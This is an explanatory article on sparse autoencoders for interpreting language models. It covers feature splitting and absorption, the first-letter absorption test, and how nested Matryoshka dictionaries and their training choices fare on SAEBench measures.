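# Nested and hierarchical sparse dictionaries: Matryoshka autoencoders, meta-autoencoders and how much a small set of general features keeps

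## What is a sparse dictionary, and why can a larger one lose general features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each piece of that activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope each entry will stand for something a person can recognise, such as French text or words that begin with S. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field of reverse-engineering trained networks into parts people can understand.

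A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector, which later layers read and add to. Researchers call this list the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, an old model that many of these experiments use, it has 768 entries. A single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things, so looking at entries one by one tells a researcher little. The standard explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Features that outnumber the dimensions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so they overlap. Researchers use SAEs to try to find the features' directions from unlabelled activations.

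### Encoder, decoder and the sparsity constraint

The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each entry in the dictionary:

f(x) = σ(E x + e)

Here E is a matrix with one row per entry, e is a vector of offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative values (and in some designs small positive ones) to zero. An entry is active if its number comes out above zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active entries, each scaled by its number, plus a constant vector b:

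x̂ = f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₘ(x) dₘ + b

A latent is one dictionary entry, consisting of an encoder row and a decoder direction d. It is better to reserve "feature" for the concept that a latent may or may not represent, since most of the problems described below come from mismatches between latents and features. The number of latents, m, is the dictionary size or width, and is usually much larger than the length of x.

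Training adjusts all of these parameters to shrink the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation and its copy. On its own this would not give a readable dictionary. With more latents than dimensions there are endless ways to write the same vector, most of them with a great many latents active at once, so training also has to hold that number down. The older way is to add a penalty to the loss:

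‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|f₁(x)| + … + |fₘ(x)|)

The bracket is the L1 norm. It replaces the count of active latents, which gives no gradient to train on, and λ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted against error. The penalty weakens every active latent, including those that should be active. The penalty can also shrink to almost zero without any gain in sparsity, if activations get smaller while decoder directions get longer to compensate. Fixing the decoder directions at length one prevents this.

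TopK SAEs drop the penalty. They keep the k largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero, so researchers choose the sparsity directly. The drawback is that a simple token gets as many latents as a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead selects activations across a batch of n tokens, keeping the n × k largest. Suppose k = 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with activations 5, 4, 3 and 1, the other with 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. In practice, some tokens have a single active latent and others have more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that a token's code no longer depends on which other tokens share its batch.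 The threshold is the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

### Scoring a dictionary

L0 is the average number of latents active per input. If three tokens activate 30, 40 and 50 latents, L0 is 40. In papers, "higher sparsity" means a lower L0.

Variance explained is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, explains 72% of the variance at an L0 of 40.

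Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when it has to work from the reconstruction. A language model's loss is its error at predicting the next token. Researchers compare that loss in three conditions: with the model untouched, with the activations at one layer set to zero, and with the SAE's reconstruction in their place. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, define the score as

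(loss with reconstruction − loss with zeros) ÷ (untouched loss − loss with zeros)

If a model's loss were 3.0 with its activations untouched, 8.0 with them replaced by zeros and 3.5 with them replaced by the reconstruction, the score would be (8.0 − 3.5) ÷ (8.0 − 3.0), or 0.9. Some researchers replace the activations with their average instead of zeros, which harms the model less and so leaves a smaller gap to recover. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for the same reconstructions from a 768-latent dictionary on GPT-2 Small, 0.915 against zeros and 0.876 against the average. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two conventions.

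A dictionary can also explain more variance without recovering more loss, because activations may vary a great deal along a direction that doesn't affect what the model does. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary that used 593 latents for a direction that had no functional effect at any position after the first token.

Neither score measures whether the latents mean what they appear to mean. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly, with a separate latent for each, and still explain nothing. Real dictionaries are far from this limit, but they move toward it as they grow.

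### General latents in a growing dictionary

In feature splitting, several specific latents replace one general latent. For example, a small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. This can be harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a dictionary with one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l, and anyone who wants the general category can combine the two. Bussmann and colleagues are more worried about splitting because the model itself may use the general concept. After a full split, the dictionary has no separate latent for that concept, and the concept's direction remains only as a component of each specific latent.

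The training objective can favour splitting a feature even when there is no finer structure to find, although a wider dictionary may sometimes resolve real structure in the model. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data from two clusters in 100 dimensions, where the true number of features is two. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two latents for every penalty weight up to about 7.

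In feature absorption, a general latent remains but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues show an example from a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fires on female words in general, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fires on "Lily" because a separate latent now fires on that name. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses sets to distinguish absorption from feature splitting. After a split, the specific latents barely overlap and together cover roughly what the old general latent covered. Under absorption, a general latent still exists but fails to fire on part of a narrower concept contained in its own.

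Feature composition merges independent concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, describes a red triangle with two active latents. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no latent for "red" or "triangle" and contains no information that the smaller one lacked.

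### The parent and the child

A small example shows why training favors absorption. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors. The parent feature p might be "starts with S" and the child feature c "is the word *short*". The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation, ignoring everything else, is 0, p or p + c.

A faithful dictionary has one latent with decoder direction p and another with decoder direction c. It represents p with one active latent and p + c with two.

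Now suppose we change the child's decoder direction to p + c and the parent's encoder row from p to p − c. The product of that row with p is still 1, so the parent latent fires on p as before. Its product with p + c is 1 − 1 = 0, so the parent latent does not fire when the child is present. The error is still zero in every case, as in the faithful dictionary, because the child's decoder direction already contains the parent. But when the child is present, only one latent fires instead of two.

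Suppose the parent occurs on 25% of tokens and the child on 5%. The faithful dictionary then uses 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 active latents per token on this pair, and the absorbing one uses 0.25. An objective that penalizes active latents will therefore favor the absorbing dictionary. A TopK rule has no such penalty, but it fixes the number of active latents, so the slot saved here can go to another feature and reduce the error there. In both cases, the sparsity constraint encourages the parent latent to stay inactive on the child's tokens, and neither L0 nor the reconstruction error reveals this.

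Chanin and colleagues prove that even partial absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, so training can move toward full absorption in small steps. Let the parent's encoder row be p − δc and the child's decoder direction be c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (faithful) to 1 (fully absorbed). Reconstruction is exact for every δ. On the activation p + c, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, so the L1 penalty is 2 − δ. Averaged over all inputs, the penalty falls as δ rises, at a rate proportional to how often the child occurs.

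The proof shows less than people conclude from it. Shi and colleagues note that it compares dictionaries within a single family, with no limit on the length of the decoder directions, and does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The result also holds if the child's decoder direction must have length one. The child's latent then has to fire at √(1 + δ²) to compensate, but the total (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²) still falls, from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1.

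Trained dictionaries largely match the algebra. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations built from four features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only alongside another, that pair showed absorption in both the encoder and decoder, while the two unrelated features showed none. A BatchTopK SAE, which had no L1 penalty, showed the same pattern on a slightly larger set of features.

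They also let the parent's strength vary a little, as it presumably does in a real model, and this produced partial absorption. With parent and child both at strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at only 0.22, which matches the length-one formula at δ = 0.78. The child latent's decoder direction contains parent and child in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent has to add a small correction when the parent is stronger than that ratio. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, no correction was needed and the parent latent did not fire. Partial absorption also appeared when the child accompanied the parent only 95% of the time, so it does not require a strict hierarchy.

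### The first-letter test

Testing whether this happens in real language models requires a general feature whose true cases are known in advance. Chanin and colleagues used a token's first letter. We can tell from the spelling whether a token starts with S, each such token is also a particular word or part of a word, and a language model can name the first letter if the prompt includes a couple of solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T". Most of the tests used Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on that model.

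For example, in a layer 3 dictionary with an L0 of 59, one latent appears to detect "starts with S" fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81. It fires on nearly every S word in a sample prompt but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires there instead. Its decoder direction points only slightly towards "starts with S", with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

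The model relies on that contribution. Chanin and colleagues switched off each latent in turn and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct letter over the others. Removing the "short" latent cut this preference by more than 6 units, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they first subtracted the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, switching off that latent no longer had a significant effect. Anyone who judged the main latent only by the examples it fires on would have accepted it as a detector for S. Such gaps hardly matter for letters, but people also hope to use latents to monitor models for bias or deception, and a detector with arbitrary gaps would miss some cases.

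The absorption rate is measured using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labels to read each token's first letter from the activations. A search then finds the latent or group of latents that best tracks the letter, adding a latent to the group only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Including these latents keeps ordinary splits, such as capital and lowercase L, from counting as absorption. A token can count as absorbed only if the probe classifies it correctly while every latent in the group is inactive. In addition, the latent with the largest effect on the model's answer must point at least slightly along the probe's direction (a cosine above 0.025), and its effect must be at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

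Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, and the rate rose with width and sparsity. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 0.35. Smaller sets of dictionaries trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, including some TopK dictionaries, also showed absorption. At low L0, the first-letter latents tended to be precise but miss many cases, while at high L0 they caught more cases but gave more false alarms. No dictionary performed as well as the probe, but F1 scores were highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The best L0 varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

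These rates are rough. The thresholds came from manual inspection, although Chanin and colleagues report that a fairly wide range of values would give similar results. They think their rate is an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a different token, so switching off latents at the original token has little effect. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has estimated the false-positive rate and that the test covers only spelling. The trend with width seems more reliable than the rate at any one width, since the same thresholds apply throughout.

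Later work mostly uses the version in SAEBench. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, this version skips the switching-off step and measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes, which makes it usable across layers. It also counts partial and shared absorption, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those of Chanin and colleagues. In the simplest reading of the SAEBench score, given in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), absorption is 30% if the main S latent misses 3 of 10 S words and other latents cover them.

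### The choice of width

This matters because small dictionaries leave features out. Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. The larger has a latent for the phrase "make sure" that has no close match in the smaller. On text where that latent is active, the smaller dictionary's squared error rises by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's. The pattern held on average across the 657 latents in the larger dictionary that had no close match in the smaller. Small dictionaries are also prone to a distortion called hedging, in which correlated features share a latent because there are too few latents to separate them.

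More width does reliably lower the error. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) restates a scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs on a GPT-4-series model, with n for width and k for L0:

error = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and shrinks faster when more latents are allowed to be active. B(k) is a floor that remains however wide the dictionary gets. Shi and colleagues caution that this floor is extrapolated from fitted curves, so a different method might get below it.

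Much of a larger dictionary's added capacity repeats what a smaller one already held. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent something new. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction in all seven designs tested but worsened absorption in six of them. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, whose training loss requires small nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own.

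Wider dictionaries do better on some measures. In models trained on board games, where researchers know the true state of the board, they recovered that state better. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is right and that users should pick one to suit the task. Users typically train a range of sizes and test each, which takes a lot of compute, and they must still choose between a small dictionary that misses "make sure" and a large one whose latent for female names does not fire on "Lily".

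## How does a Matryoshka autoencoder order features from general to specific?

A Matryoshka SAE is a large dictionary with several smaller dictionaries nested inside it, like Russian dolls. Its latents have a fixed order, and each smaller dictionary is a prefix, a run of latents that starts at the first one. During training, the first few thousand latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must each of the longer prefixes, up to the full dictionary. The aim is for the short prefixes to keep the general latents of a small SAE, such as the one for female words, and for the rest of the dictionary to add specific ones such as "Lily".

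### From nested dropout to nested dictionaries

The idea is older than SAEs. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, applied it to ordinary autoencoders, which compress data into a short list of numbers called units. At each training step they picked a random cut-off, deleted every unit after it and trained the network to reconstruct its input from the rest. Unit 1 is always kept, while unit 50 is kept only if the cut-off is 50 or later. Each unit can therefore depend on earlier units but not on later ones.

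They proved that this fixes the order completely when the decoder is linear and its directions are perpendicular and have length one. The best solution then has the same directions as principal component analysis (PCA), which orders the directions in a dataset from most variance to least. Without the cut-offs, the same autoencoder finds the space these directions span, but not the individual directions or their order.

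Nested parts can also be trained at several cut-offs in each step, instead of drawing one. *Rank Ordered Autoencoders* (2016) points out that a running sum gives the reconstructions for all the cut-offs at once, with little extra memory. In *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier with 2,048 numbers per picture and added up its losses at only nine sizes, doubling from 8 to 2,048. Using just the first m numbers, the classifier was at least as accurate as a separate network trained with only m. When the classifier started with a few numbers and used more only if its confidence was low, it needed about 37 on average to match the accuracy of a fixed network with 512.

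In December 2024, Noa Nabeshima and, independently, a team of Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda applied this to SAEs. Both chose the name Matryoshka. Nabeshima drew the prefix lengths at random, while the team fixed them in advance. The 2025 paper by Bussmann and colleagues combines the two projects and tests both versions.

### One training step

Let m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ be the prefix sizes, with mₙ the size of the full dictionary, and let x̂ᵢ be the reconstruction that uses only the first mᵢ latents and the constant vector b. The loss is the sum of the squared errors:

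‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

In practice, the loss also includes a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. With n = 1, the loss is that of a flat dictionary.

The main dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B has 65,536 latents and five prefixes, of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. As in a flat SAE, each training step begins with the encoder computing a number for every latent, and the BatchTopK rule then picks the active latents once from the whole dictionary. No prefix has its own quota of active latents, although some later methods use nested quotas for the prefixes.

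The difference is in the decoder, which starts from b, adds the active latents among the first 2,048 and computes the squared error. It then adds the active latents from the next group, 2,049 to 6,144, to the running total and computes the error again. After the fifth group, the running total is the ordinary full reconstruction. Training adds the five errors and adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the sum.

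A latent in the first group thus affects all five errors, while a latent in the last group affects only one. Rippel and colleagues show the effect by rewriting their objective as a sum of the improvements from successive units, each weighted by how often that unit remains after truncation. The weights decrease from the first unit to the last, so the objective is lowest when the biggest improvements come first.

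SAEs that use a sparsity penalty can include the penalty in every prefix's loss. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs don't need this term because their selection rule already sets the sparsity.

Training with the nested loss takes less compute than training five SAEs, because the encoder runs only once and the decoder adds each latent only once. Most of the extra work is scoring the partial reconstructions. With five prefixes, Bussmann and colleagues found that training took about 50% longer than for a standard SAE. A user can later drop all latents after a chosen prefix and keep a smaller dictionary without retraining.

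### The cost of a silent parent

The earlier example had a parent feature p, "starts with S", and a child feature c, "is the word *short*", as perpendicular vectors of length one. Suppose the parent latent is the only latent in the first prefix and the child latent joins it in the second, which is the full dictionary. The squared errors on the activation p + c are then:

| Dictionary | First prefix | Full dictionary | Sum |
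|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: the parent latent fires | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbing: the parent latent is silent | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the faithful dictionary, the first prefix reconstructs p and misses c, which leaves an error of ‖c‖² = 1. In the absorbing dictionary, the first prefix reconstructs nothing, so the error is ‖p + c‖² = 2. A flat loss includes only the full-dictionary error, which is the same for both, so it favours the absorbing dictionary because that one uses one fewer active latent.

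Under the nested loss, absorption uses one fewer active latent and adds 1 to the error. With a penalty of λ for each active latent, counted once, absorption lowers the total loss only if λ is above 1. If every prefix's loss includes the penalty, absorption reduces the penalty by 2λ and lowers the total loss when λ is above ½. In a flat dictionary, it lowers the loss at any λ above zero. A BatchTopK SAE has no λ, so absorption lowers its nested loss only if the slot freed by the inactive parent latent reduces errors elsewhere by more than 1 in total.

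Partial absorption is harder to remove. In the family of dictionaries from Chanin and colleagues' proof, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ on the child's tokens, and the child latent's direction supplies the missing δp. The first prefix's error then rises from 1 to 1 + δ², while an L1 penalty on the full dictionary falls by λδ. For small δ the penalty falls by more than the error rises, and their sum is lowest at δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the parent latent fires at 0.95 on "short" instead of 1. A flat loss would keep falling until δ = 1, where the parent latent no longer fires on "short".

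This only works if a prefix ends between the parent and child latents. If both are in the same group, every partial reconstruction contains either both or neither, and the parent can stop firing on the child's tokens with no more penalty than in a flat dictionary. With 2,048 latents in the first group alone, some parents and children will probably share a group.

### The toy tree and the children's stories

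Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They arranged the features in a tree and gave each its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. A feature could be present only if its parent was, and each link in the tree had its own probability. The root was always present and did not count as a feature. They then trained a flat SAE and a Matryoshka SAE for 40,000 steps, each with 20 latents, one per feature.

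At each training step, the Matryoshka SAE had ten prefixes. One was always the full dictionary, and the lengths of the other nine came from a truncated Pareto distribution, which gives mostly short prefixes and occasionally long ones. The sparsity penalty adjusted automatically so that the average number of active latents would match the true average of about 1.23 features.

The flat SAE showed absorption in both its activations and its decoder directions. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents stayed active whichever child was present, and the decoder directions matched the true ones almost one for one. Small overlaps remained. This is expected because, in a prefix that contains a parent but not its children, the parent latent can lower the error slightly by shifting its decoder direction towards theirs.

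In the toy setting, the SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features, and its sparsity target came from the ground truth. This made the task easier than it is for a language model, where nobody knows the number of features or their true sparsity.

The second test used the four-layer model trained on children's stories. In a flat dictionary of 1,000 latents for this model, a general latent for female words no longer fired on "Lily". Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 25 times as many latents (25,000) at the same average sparsity. It kept a latent that fired on female words broadly, including "Lily", and also had separate latents for Lily, Sue and female names. This is one example, chosen to illustrate the problem, but absorption was also much lower in the first-letter test on Gemma-2-2B.

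### Prefix sizes, weights and gradients

Training a Matryoshka SAE requires choosing how many prefixes to use, how long to make them and how heavily to weight each. Bussmann and colleagues tested these choices one at a time on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained each variant on 200 million tokens, compared with 500 million for the main dictionaries. Most variants had about 65,000 latents because differences between them were clearer at that width than at 16,000.

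They compared three, five and ten groups and found a trade-off between predicting text and keeping general latents intact. One measure was spurious correlation removal, which tests whether switching off a few latents can rid a classifier of an unwanted association, such as the one between nurses and women.

| Groups | Latents in the first group | Result compared with five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,192 | More loss recovered, but worse on absorption and spurious correlation removal |
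| 5 | 2,048 | – |
| 10 | 384 | Slightly better on absorption, but much less loss recovered and harder to interpret |

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the exact number of groups is not critical and that five is a reasonable compromise. But the size of the first group changed along with the number of groups, so the experiment cannot show whether the ten-group version predicts poorly because it has ten losses or because its first 384 latents must reconstruct the whole input on their own.

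Weighting each prefix's loss in proportion to the number of latents it adds has an effect similar to using fewer groups. For prefixes holding 25%, 50% and 100% of the latents, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of a third each, which emphasizes the full reconstruction. The model then predicted text about as well as with a flat BatchTopK dictionary, and better than with equal weights, but absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse. Bussmann and colleagues kept equal weights because the gap in prediction disappeared with longer training, wider dictionaries and more active latents. The best weights are not settled, and *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies them in a toy model with one parent and three children.

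Bussmann and colleagues also tested a variant in which the error of a large prefix no longer adjusts the latents of the smaller prefixes inside it. Whenever a new group joined, they treated the running total from the earlier groups as a constant. The first group then learned only from its own error, and each later group learned to fill in what the earlier ones had missed. At low L0 this reduced absorption further. That fits the algebra, because an inactive parent latent helps the full dictionary by using one fewer active latent and harms only the short prefix. In this variant the parent no longer learned from the full dictionary's error. But loss recovered, spurious correlation removal and sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a concept, all got worse. Early latents evidently do better when training takes account of what the later ones will add.

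Random prefix lengths let a boundary fall between any two latents, so no pair shares a group permanently, but they showed no measured benefit over fixed lengths. In dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, with three, five or ten prefixes per step, random lengths did about as well as fixed ones on most measures and slightly worse on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. They can also complicate training across several processors, so Bussmann and colleagues used fixed lengths for their main dictionaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a version that does use random lengths, drawing between one and four per step from a range of 64 to 32,768, with every doubling equally likely, and always adding the full dictionary.

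Other researchers have adopted the method widely enough that its default settings matter. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used Matryoshka training for Google's public collection of SAEs on the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also relied on the ordering when they built dictionaries that span several layers. They used prefixes of the single-layer SAEs as a starting point, on the assumption that the early latents are the ones worth keeping. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to MAIRA-2, a model for medical images.

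### Usefulness and generality

The nested loss puts a latent early if doing so lowers the reconstruction error of the short prefixes. It doesn't measure how general a concept is. For perpendicular features, a latent reduces the error by the share of tokens on which its feature occurs times the square of the feature's strength. A feature of strength 1 on 25% of tokens reduces the error by 0.25, while a feature of strength 3 on 5% of tokens reduces it by 0.45 and would come first.

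General features tend to be common, so ordering features by frequency often matches ordering them by generality. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, Bussmann and colleagues found that the first 2,304 accounted for about 22 of the 32 latents active on an average token. These latents certainly fire often, but a latent can fire often because its feature is common, even if that feature isn't broad in meaning.

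The nested loss can even encourage absorption when the child is strong enough. Suppose the activation on "short" is p + 3c instead of p + c, with the parent on 25% of tokens and the child on 5%, as before. If the first prefix holds only the parent latent, it misses 3c on the child's tokens, and the average error is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. If it holds only a child latent with direction c, it misses p everywhere, and the error is 0.25. If it holds only a child latent that has absorbed the parent, with direction p + 3c, it misses p only on the other S words, and the error is 0.20, the lowest of the three. The parent latent then joins in a later group and can stay inactive on "short" without adding error.

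At these frequencies, the order reverses once the child is more than twice as strong as the parent. In Chanin and colleagues' example from Gemma-2-2B, the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the main latent for S. If the features differed by the same factor, a word would have to make up about 4% of all S words to come first. Most words are rarer than that, which may be why the method does well on first letters, but a few might be common enough.

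Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, object that Matryoshka training orders the latents only partly, because those within a group remain interchangeable. They instead make every latent its own group. They give a proof that, if the features are sparse and distinct enough to be identifiable, the best solution recovers all of them in order of how often they occur. The proof assumes that ordering features by frequency minimises the loss. That is reasonable if features have similar strengths, as in the paper's test data, but the example of the strong child shows how the assumption can fail.

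Their test used 100 artificial features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, and there was no hierarchy among them. They correlated each latent's position with the frequency rank of the feature it matched best. A correlation of 1 would mean the latents were perfectly ordered by frequency.

| Training | Correlation with the true order | Average cosine with the true directions |
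|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, five random prefixes | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, five fixed prefixes | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Every latent its own group | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Interchangeable latents can explain at most part of the Matryoshka SAEs' poor results, because five equal groups in the right order would give a correlation of about 0.96 even if the order inside each group were random. The low cosines suggest that the Matryoshka SAEs mostly failed to find the features, in which case their order means little. The correlation for fixed prefixes also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.67. Wang and colleagues were surprised that their stricter method also had the lowest reconstruction error. In a second set of artificial tests, it still ordered features better than the alternatives but had a higher reconstruction error.

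*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a Matryoshka SAE trained on representations of animal and plant photographs from iNaturalist, which organizes its species in a tree. The group sizes were 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536, to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each latent, the researchers took the 16 photographs that activated it most and measured how far down the tree each pair still shared a branch. Latents in later groups tended to respond to more closely related species, so the order by usefulness roughly followed the order by generality, at least when the group sizes came from the tree.

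Some theoretical work treats this agreement as an extra assumption. *SAE++* (2026) simplifies each prefix to a set of perpendicular directions and measures how far the space they span is from the space of the concepts the prefix should represent. The training loss compares the reconstruction only with the activation, so it does not directly reduce this mismatch. The result for Matryoshka SAEs in *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the smallest prefix has already converged to the parent's direction.

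Their result also shows a drawback of putting the parent first. Take a family such as apple, banana and pear, in which each child's direction is the parent's plus α times a direction of its own. If k children are present at once, an SAE with one latent per child has no error and a penalty of λk. An SAE with only the parent latent has a penalty of λ and an error of α²k, because it misses each child's own part. The parent alone gives a lower total loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 2 for two children and α = 1. But if the parent latent is already firing, adding a latent for one child's own part removes an error of α² and adds a penalty of λ, so the threshold drops to α², or 1 in this example. At penalties between 1 and 2, a Matryoshka SAE of this kind would represent "fruit" but lose the difference between apple and banana, which an SAE with one latent per child would keep. Zhang and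 colleagues also call this loss of the children absorption, although it is the reverse of a parent latent with gaps.

Even when a Matryoshka SAE orders its latents from general to specific, it does not record which specific latents belong to which general one. A latent's position indicates only which prefixes contain it. The "Lily" latent could refine the latent for female words, the one for names, both or neither, and the loss would be the same.

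Bussmann and colleagues drew family trees of latents for the children's-story model, but they built them after training from flat dictionaries of increasing size. They treated a latent in a larger dictionary as the child of one in a smaller dictionary if the two had similar activations on the tokens where the child fired, after adjusting for how strongly each could fire. Some latents passed the threshold for several parents. To keep the diagrams readable, Bussmann and colleagues placed each latent only under its closest match.

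## What do nested dictionaries gain and lose in tests?

A latent for female words that still fires on "Lily" is a good sign, but it is one latent in a very small model. For a broader test, Bussmann and colleagues trained their main Matryoshka SAE, a 65,536-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, at five sparsity levels (average L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320). They compared it with six flat designs from SAEBench: ReLU (the original design, with an L1 penalty), TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU and P-annealing. These differ mainly in how they choose active latents or penalise them. JumpReLU, for example, learns a separate threshold for each latent.

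All the SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. The closest comparison is with BatchTopK, because the Matryoshka SAEs use the same selection rule and differ only in their loss. The scores below are for full dictionaries, not short prefixes used alone.

### Absorption and reconstruction

At an L0 of 40, the two designs compared as follows:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
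| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | about 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The absorption rate comes from SAEBench's version of the first-letter test. Roughly, the main latents for a letter miss half of its words in the flat dictionary and one in twenty in the Matryoshka SAE. The second row measures splitting. The flat dictionary missed far more words even though it had about three times as many latents per letter, which should make absorption less likely because each extra latent could fire on words the others miss.

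However, the Matryoshka SAE explained two percentage points less variance. Bussmann and colleagues expected some drop, because absorption saves active latents and the nested loss gives up that saving. At the higher L0s, Gemma predicted text about as well with reconstructions from either kind of SAE. The researchers suggest that Matryoshka latents may capture more of what the model uses. At the least, the variance these SAEs miss seems to matter little for prediction at those L0s.

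They also measured how much the latents overlap by finding each latent's highest decoder cosine similarity with any other latent, then averaging these values. In the earlier example, the faithful directions p and c have a cosine of 0, while p and the absorbing direction p + c have a cosine of 0.71. The average was considerably lower for Matryoshka SAEs, and a test with meta-SAEs gave a consistent result. But a high cosine doesn't prove that a dictionary is distorted, because the model itself may represent related concepts in similar directions.

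### Probing and switching latents off

First letters are only one kind of concept. Three other tests in SAEBench use concepts such as professions, sentiment and languages.

Bussmann and colleagues tested sparse probing on 35 yes-or-no tasks covering professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. For each task, they averaged each latent's activation over the tokens of each text, picked the most relevant latent and trained a classifier on that latent alone. The classifier does worse if a dictionary spreads "French" over several latents, or if its French latent doesn't activate on some French text.

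The spurious correlation removal test starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, a classifier trained to recognise nurses from examples in which every nurse is a woman and everyone else is a man can succeed by detecting gender instead of profession. Researchers find the latents most associated with gender, set them to zero and test the classifier on balanced examples. The score is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and an unbiased one that this closes. If the biased classifier is 60% accurate, the unbiased one 90% and the repaired one 75%, the score is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5.

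Targeted probe perturbation uses several classifiers, such as one for each of four professions. Researchers switch off the latents that matter most to one classifier and measure how much accuracy every classifier loses. If the nurse classifier loses 20 points and the other three lose an average of 5, the score is the difference, 0.15. A high score means the dictionary keeps the professions in separate latents.

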